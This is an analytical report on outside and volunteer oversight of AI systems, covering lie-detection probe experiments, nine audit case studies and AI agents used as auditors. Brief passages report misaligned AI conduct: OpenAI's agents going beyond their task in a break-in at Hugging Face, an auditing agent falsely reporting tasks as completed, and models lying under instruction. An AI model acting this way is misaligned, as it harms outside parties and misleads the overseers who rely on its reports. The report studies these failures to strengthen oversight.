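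The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had access to only the prediction, it scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or parameters. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. Together, these gains brought it to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable, although the average includes very small probes and probes with only one query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

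#### Lies

In the third task, the language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. From the text alone, it scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

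The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models under pressure lied by changing their usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. For that kind of lie, more access made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

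### What volunteers can take from the experiments

The results are encouraging for fairness tests of a public product. Even the largest probe would run on a laptop, and many people can share the work of sending queries. The practical limits are the cost of the queries and the risk that the company will suspend the testers' accounts. Volunteers would still need to choose test cases well, because sending more queries doesn't make up for badly chosen ones.

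Extra volunteers who see only yes-or-no answers would not make the method that Goyal and colleagues tested more effective against manipulation. But volunteers could donate the answers they receive in everyday use, which the experiment did not include, and an auditor could compare them with the official test results. A company can give special answers to an auditor it recognises, but it can't easily do so for thousands of ordinary customers. The comparison would not prove which answers were manipulated, but a consistent difference would need explaining.

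Lie detection from text alone would be less useful in practice than its test scores suggest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 80% of lies while wrongly flagging about 16% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 1,000 were lies, it would flag 8 of them and about 158 honest ones, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. Volunteers could use it to choose replies for closer reading, but not to accuse a company. They can do better with open-weight models, such as the four in the study, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and examine every layer.

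Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over these resources. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead. That could suit a large group of independent testers with limited access, but only for tasks where extra queries can make up for not seeing the internals. They did so reasonably well for fairness but hardly at all for manipulation.

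### Why small simulations may not settle the dispute

The first two experiments used artificial data and classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a frontier model. The third used real language models, but ones well below the current frontier, and trained the probes on lies the models had been told to tell. The poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a model that deceives people for its own reasons may leave different traces.

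The researchers also had advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew the correct answer for every training example and could train their fairness probe on 1,155 models whose gaps they had measured. Their charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, but an auditor would not know in advance which run was best. However, the results do not set an upper limit on what black-box testers can do, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

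Most importantly for the Hugging Face case, the experiments varied access to a model, not to the company that runs it. Goyal and colleagues say their approach could extend to training data, documents and logs, but have not tried this. METR's researchers needed the agents' transcripts and messages, and a full investigation would also have needed records of what OpenAI's staff did after each alert. Volunteers could not query the main model because it was never public, and questioning ChatGPT would not have produced those records.

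## What the cases have in common and what carries over to frontier AI

METR's researchers saw far more of OpenAI than Brazil's volunteers saw of their Congress. Yet the volunteers got some money returned, while no decision by OpenAI is clearly due to METR's investigation. The nine outside efforts also differ widely in pay, speed and results.

| Case | Who did the work | Access | Time taken | Main finding | Change it caused | Still active? |
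|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims, Brazil | Volunteers, plus eight people paid for three months | Public records | Five months to prepare, about six years in use | Hundreds of suspicious claims | Some repayments | No |
| BOSCO, Spain | Paid staff of a non-profit | Published rules, then the specification and test cases | About a year to find errors, seven years to win in court | The program could refuse people who qualified | Some corrections, by Civio's account, and a Supreme Court ruling | Yes |
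| Risk scores, Florida and the Netherlands | Salaried journalists | From public records to the model itself | One to two and a half years each | Worse treatment of some groups | None clearly due to the journalists | Investigations finished |
| Credit scores, Germany | Unpaid donors, paid staff and journalists | Donated credit reports | Less than a year | Two versions of a score could disagree about the same person | None proved | No |
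| Hiring-tool audits, New York | Students for course credit, salaried researchers | Employers' public web pages | 17 days of searching | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | Supplied companies for two official reviews | Search finished, tracker uncertain |
| Chatbot contests | Mostly unpaid contestants | Black-box | 50 minutes each at first, later up to a month | Chatbots accepted false premises, and agents failed under attack | None clearly due to the contests | Yes |
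| Grok's images | Unpaid victims and users, then paid researchers | Public posts | Three days for the first analysis | Millions of sexualised images | Complaints and news reports led to restrictions and investigations, mostly before the counts | Official cases open |
| AI companies' safety rules | A small non-profit | Published documents | Five days for the OpenAI complaint | OpenAI probably broke its own rules | None confirmed | Yes |
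| Hugging Face break-in | Professional researchers | Inside access, by invitation | Six days on site | Agents knowingly went beyond their task | None clearly due to the investigation | Inquiry finished |

### Access, skill, money and authority

Nine cases are too few to prove what makes outside oversight work, and projects that failed early left less of a record to study. But the cases are evidence against some simple explanations.

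Better access did not bring more change. Journalists obtained Rotterdam's model, but the city had already stopped using it. Civio says it got errors corrected with the help of two released documents, and the women who complained about Grok needed only the replies to their own posts. Access made more difference to what outsiders could prove. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recounts that Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches records belonging to the same person. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human-rights findings instead of an audit.

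Some auditors distrust inside access. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) quotes a journalist who says such access "can actually be a trap", because an insider's view is limited and a system's outputs are what affect people. That is a good argument for testing a welfare score or a public chatbot from outside, but it doesn't help with OpenAI's prototype, which never had any public outputs.

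Skill does not explain the results well either. Cornell's students had an hour of training, and their search helped supply the cases for two official reviews. ProPublica's analysis was much more demanding, but Broward County changed nothing. Skill did affect whether findings held up, since experienced researchers had to remove the students' many mistakes. Birhane and colleagues argue that an auditor's choice of target and goals usually affects the outcome more than the details of the testing do. In their survey, audits had more impact when the auditors named a specific product and said what its operator should do.

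Funding explains which projects lasted, but not which ones succeeded. Serenata's founders left to earn a living, while Civio could pay people through seven years of litigation. The newsrooms were also well funded, but their investigations led to few decisions.

The common factor that best fits the cases is an authority with the power to act. Spain's Supreme Court, New York's Comptroller and the regulators investigating Grok could all do things that no outsider could. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe another example in Buenos Aires, where two civil-society organisations challenged a facial-recognition system that the city was supposed to use only to find fugitives. Experts examined the system on a court's orders and found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. The system was then ruled unconstitutional.

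*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch city's algorithm register, explains the difference in legal terms. Civil-society groups have no formal authority over a city and can only influence those who do. A municipal ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints, has a mandate from the city council, and the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations.

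But having such an authority is not enough. Brazilian prosecutors considered most of the expense claims too small to pursue, California's Attorney General has announced nothing about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and a Spanish ministry has very probably ignored its own Supreme Court for a year. An authority is also not always necessary, since some Brazilian politicians repaid money only because a tweet had embarrassed them.

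### What professional auditors say they lack

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools, and catalogued 390 tools. More than a hundred measure a system's performance, but only about a dozen support advocacy and two help auditors communicate their results. This fits Birhane and colleagues' argument that auditors concentrate too much on testing, although the same five researchers wrote both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

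Access to data was one of the practitioners' most common complaints. Companies that gave auditors access often left out important details, such as how they had sampled the data. One auditor said access usually goes to people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Auditors who collected their own data had to write custom programs to copy it from websites, and these programs kept breaking. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which ones could sensibly be combined.

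Auditors also feared that breaking a platform's terms of service could expose them to prosecution under the main US anti-hacking law, and a journalist called the amount of legal help needed for a single tool "insane". Many wanted clearer standards, because laws increasingly require audits without specifying what the auditor should measure.

The interviews covered people employed in North America and Europe, not unpaid volunteers. Volunteers have the same problems, but without an employer's lawyers or a salary for the weeks spent cleaning data. However, the fieldwork ended in 2023, and AI tools have since made scraping and cleaning data much easier.

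### What ordinary people judge well and badly

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people without auditing expertise to assess descriptions of public-sector AI systems. Each person judged up to three of 13 scenarios, which included housing allocation and the detection of immigration fraud. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups it might hurt. The researchers compared these answers with their own.

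The participants distinguished serious risks from minor ones. On a five-point scale, they rated immigration fraud detection 4.33 on average and a system for optimising renewable energy 3.20. Their ratings rose only slightly with the severity the researchers had assigned. Each extra point of severity added 0.14 to the average rating, so moving from the bottom of the researchers' scale to the top would add just over half a point.

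They were less thorough about who might suffer. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers had listed, but on average they found only 52% of the listed groups. They usually remembered race and national origin, but missed age in more than half of the cases where the researchers thought it relevant, and parental status in about seven out of ten. Amsterdam's officials also forgot to check parents when they corrected their welfare model, so amateurs are not the only people who overlook groups. A checklist would probably help both amateurs and officials.

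The study has important limits. The researchers used their own opinions as the right answers, and the participants were paid online workers, not people who had to live with these systems. Participants also saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker looked for unfairness, which may have prompted them to do the same. Most importantly, they only read descriptions and never tested any software. The results suggest that ordinary people can anticipate many harms, but provide no evidence that they can prove one.

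The variety of everyday users' lives gives them an advantage that training cannot. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research showing that these users find failures experts overlook, especially ones that arise only in a particular context. But no fixed group can cover everything someone might ask a chatbot, and inventing harmful prompts burdens testers. The experts' advantage in spotting problems may be small. In *Vipera* (2025), a study of a tool for auditing image generators, experts and general users drew on much the same sources of insight, such as looking at the pictures, comparing prompts and remembering their own experiences.

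Checking technical work is harder. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed business users AI-written data analyses with plain-language explanations. They repeatedly warned the users that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find any. The users still missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Breaking the analysis into clear steps and offering alternatives for each decision helped, but people often struggled to reason through the steps and alternatives. A volunteer project can still invite almost anyone to look for problems, but it needs a few experienced people to check the numbers before it accuses anybody.

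### Few audits in the Global South

Most people who audit AI systems live in a few rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom in 2024.

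The count excludes investigative journalism and advocacy, which are kinds of outside scrutiny that proved important elsewhere. It includes work that required little cooperation from the operator. In Argentina, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published methodology of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy to reconstruct how it worked, and found contaminated training data.

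Some audits are completed but never made public. Between 2019 and 2020, Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American government's model for finding children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children on how likely they were to enter a programme that separates children from their families, because that was easier to predict than actual harm. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 for how well it ranked children by risk, but at the threshold the government used, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The auditors had the data and the expertise, but parents and journalists could not use their findings. Eticas still does not name the country, so nobody else can check its account.

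Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding rather than ability, and want development banks and foundations to require independent evaluation of the AI systems they pay for. Eticas carries out such evaluations, so they have an interest in this. But Eticas's record supports the claim that the work need not be expensive. Its small teams assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found practical improvements to recommend.

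Money alone may not give local evaluators much control. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 test of AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. It is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the test by itself.

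### What AI agents add, and the mistakes they make

AI agents can now do some of the repetitive work that used to require a crowd. AlgorithmWatch needed about 1,500 volunteers with a browser extension to study Instagram. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) examines how X chooses posts for its users. Instead of recruiting volunteers, the six researchers created 1,120 accounts and had an AI model operate them for 24 days around the 2024 US election.

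The researchers wrote 14 characters, each with an age, home, education and political outlook based on American survey data. Each character had 80 accounts. For every post, the model decided whether that character would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. In a quarter of the accounts, everything X could see matched the character. In each of the other quarters, the researchers changed one visible detail: age, gender or location. The character's behaviour stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the posts X showed had to come from its response to that detail. Lighthouse Reports had also changed one trait at a time in Rotterdam, but it needed the model file to do so.

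The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views. X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than its chronological feed. Changing the characters' age, gender or location had little effect on average. Some characters did see significantly different posts, but only about twice as many characters as chance would produce, so roughly half of those results may be flukes.

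Standard software for recognising political and polarising posts did poorly on election material, so the researchers built their own AI classifier and tested it against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. A law clinic helped them, and they designed the accounts to avoid detection by X. A volunteer group might manage the programming today but still find the legal risk too high.

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) measured an agent's mistakes more directly. Californians have a legal right to ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for a copy of their data. The researchers had an agent visit 456 brokers' websites, go through the request forms without submitting them, and look for eight kinds of misleading or obstructive design. They had first examined 100 of the sites themselves.

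| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems the agent reported that the researchers had also found | 88% |
| Problems the researchers had found that the agent also reported | 74% |
| Cases of hidden information that the agent reported | 40% |
| Tasks the agent said it had completed on the first 100 sites | 95% |
| Tasks it had completed there | 87% |
| Tasks it said it had completed on the other 356 sites | 89% |
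| Tasks it had completed there | 79% |

The agent was good at detecting a problem on a single page, such as an unnecessary step, but poor at combining clues from several pages. The first three figures may overstate its performance, because the researchers took some of the examples in its instructions from the same 100 sites. But the two people who labelled the sites often disagreed at first, so some of the agent's apparent errors are debatable.

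False reports of completion are the most worrying result for compliance checks. In the larger run, the agent wrongly reported success on about 36 sites. A volunteer group could have an agent repeat the Cornell students' search for bias audits. If the agent gave up early on a website but reported that it had finished, the group might record a published audit as missing.

Coding agents have a related weakness, because their errors add up over a series of tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave them series of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. The agents could complete most of the requests individually, but they completed only about half of the series, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking something that had worked before. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get twenty in a row right only 36% of the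 time, if the errors are independent. The tested agents also built later work on mistakes they had not noticed, and when asked to review code, they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

Audits have many dependent steps too. If an agent joins two tables incorrectly at the start, every later chart may look professional but be wrong. Asking a second agent to check the first may not help much, and Virk and Liu's experiment suggests that non-programmers would not reliably catch the mistake either. A small group can reduce the risk by working out some cases by hand and comparing the agent's answers with them. It should also publish its code and data, so that someone like Barenstein, who found ProPublica's error, can check them.

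Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment on X used GPT-4o and the one on data brokers used GPT-5, both now old. But in the coding study, which dates from November 2026, agents still had serious trouble noticing their own errors.

### Which parts of frontier oversight many people can share

What outsiders can see limits their role in frontier AI more than how clever they are or how many of them there are.

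| Task | What outsiders normally see | Can many volunteers do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures in released products | Their own prompts and the answers | Yes, if companies do not ban their accounts |
| Checking published promises | Safety frameworks, test scores and company reports | Yes, if the promise is specific |
| Collecting incidents | Users' reports and donated conversations | Yes, with experienced people to check them |
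| Testing unreleased models | Nothing, unless the company invites them | No |
| Monitoring AI agents inside a company | What the company discloses, or damage outside it | No |
| Examining how a company trained a model | Selected facts in its reports | No |
| Checking whether thieves could copy a model | Very little, and testing without permission may be a crime | No |

Having more people helps with the first three tasks to different degrees. Released products need many testers because people use them in so many languages and situations. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers can't identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in a setting the developers never considered. Tracking promises takes fewer people. A dozen careful readers could probably follow the frameworks of all the leading companies, and a thousand would add little. Incident reporting depends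 on whoever is there when something goes wrong, so it helps if more users know where to report.

Adding volunteers does not help with the last four tasks. Outsiders may notice the consequences of a failure inside a company, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but by then the harm has begun. Models with public weights are a partial exception, although the weights don't reveal how the company made decisions. Other outsiders with legal powers or an invitation can do the private tasks, which is why professional audits and safe harbours solve different problems.

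Some effects of AI may be impossible to audit. Birhane and colleagues mention that surveillance discourages people from speaking freely and that power is concentrated in a few companies. Neither volunteers nor professionals with full access can demonstrate these effects by testing a product.

### The chance of catching a rare failure

Even with released products, testing and ordinary use reveal different things. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. If *p* is the chance of a failure in one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

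1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any ordinary conversation, then 1,000 tests that resemble such conversations have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one failure. A volunteer group could spend weeks on those tests and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbot was safe. A million ordinary conversations would contain ten failures on average, and would almost certainly contain at least one.

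But outsiders see only what users report, and most people who get a strange answer don't report it. If users report 1% of the failures, outsiders will receive 0.1 reports on average from a million conversations, which gives them about a 10% chance of receiving even one.

| Evidence available to outsiders | Average number they see | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests | 0.01 failures | 1% |
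| All of 1 million conversations | 10 failures | More than 99.99% |
| Reports from 1 million conversations, with 1% of failures reported | 0.1 reports | 10% |
| Reports from 1 million conversations, with 10% of failures reported | 1 report | 63% |
| Reports from 30 million conversations, with 1% of failures reported | 3 reports | 95% |

Making it easier to report a failure can therefore produce as many extra reports as adding millions of users. Raising the reporting rate from 1% to 10% increases the expected number of reports tenfold. Testers could match that increase only by running many more tests, and they would need about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding this failure.

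Skilled testers don't choose their conversations at random, however. If they suspect that the failure occurs when a user mentions a certain medicine, and it happens in one in 100 of those conversations, then 1,000 tests on that subject will almost certainly find it. Volunteers can use a user's report to decide what to test. This works less well for failures that emerge only after weeks of conversation, or that users don't report because they don't recognise them, such as false legal advice that they believe.

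The company is in a much better position because it may hold all million conversations and can search them. An outside report may be most useful as a reason to make the company conduct that search.

### Joining volunteers to paid staff, regulators and auditors

None of the nine cases relied on volunteers alone throughout. Even Serenata paid its programmers for a few months. The practical question is therefore what kind of organisation volunteers should work with.

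A small paid team can keep the software running and check findings while volunteers contribute evidence. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a version of this in which the people affected by a system help choose what to investigate. They then collect evidence with professional auditors, who combine it with technical analysis and use it in campaigns or legal action. This gives volunteers more influence than the DEF CON contestants had, but the foundation is describing its own method and gives no figures on results.

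People may contribute for longer if they get something back. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), which introduces a new group for people doing this sort of work, describes Turkopticon as an example. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used this browser plug-in to rate the people who offered work. The ratings helped workers decide which jobs to take, and the data later helped researchers understand the platform. OpenSCHUFA asked people to photograph their credit reports for someone else's study, and about nine in ten dropped out. A reporting tool for chatbots might keep more users if it showed them whether others had seen the same failure.

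Volunteers can make up for their lack of authority by working with a regulator. They can gather many leads, and an official with subpoena power can find out which are violations. In the Dutch study, de Troya and colleagues brought together eight people from a city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil-society groups to map a program that helps decide who gets welfare. The group identified dangers missing from the city's public register, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. A study of eight people in one city can't show that the method works generally, and identifying dangers is easier than removing them. But the ombudsmen's offices can investigate what the group finds.

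This arrangement is weak because a regulator can ignore what it receives. In Brazil, the office that handled expenses answered only about one in ten of Serenata's requests. Volunteers would have better reason to continue if the law required the regulator to answer each well-supported complaint publicly within a fixed time, even if the answer was that the evidence was too weak.

Professional auditors could use volunteers' reports to decide what to examine inside a company. If twenty users described the same dangerous answer, an auditor with access to the logs could count how often it occurred and check whether staff already knew about it. The volunteers would not need to see anyone's private conversations, and the auditor would depend less on examples the company had chosen. None of the nine cases tested this arrangement at a frontier company. The closest was in New York, where the Comptroller's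 staff re-examined employers whose audits the ACLU and Cornell had collected.

### False alarms, dependence and free labour

A reporting system that attracts more people will also attract more mistaken reports. In the example of the rare failure, suppose one ordinary conversation in 10,000 leads to a mistaken report. A million conversations would produce 100 mistaken reports and, on average, 0.1 genuine ones. Someone would have to sort through them all, and a company could use the mistaken reports to discredit the genuine ones. Requiring a saved conversation and a second person who can reproduce the problem would remove many mistakes. It would also remove some genuine failures that happen too rarely to reproduce, so those reports need to be stored separately until a pattern appears.

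Dependence on the company is harder to notice. Adan and colleagues distinguish evaluators who own or control the resources they need from those who rely on free credits that a provider can withdraw. They cite research suggesting that such reliance can influence findings even when nobody censors them. METR acknowledged a related worry about future invitations. A volunteer group that pays for its own queries has more freedom but can afford fewer queries. Funding from several foundations or a public body would reduce the pressure from AI companies, although those funders have interests too.

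Unpaid work can also make an organisation look more open than it is. Auditors who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues warned against "participation washing", in which an organisation consults the public for appearances but gives them no real influence. They wanted participants to receive fair pay and have a say in how the system is developed as well as how it is tested. This matters particularly when the work involves reading or inventing abusive material, which few people would do for long without pay or support.

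Volunteers may make it easier for a government to neglect its own job. New York's consumer department relied on outsiders' lists for its review, and later declined to set up its own process for finding unreported violations. It still had a law to enforce the next year, when the students had no duty to return.
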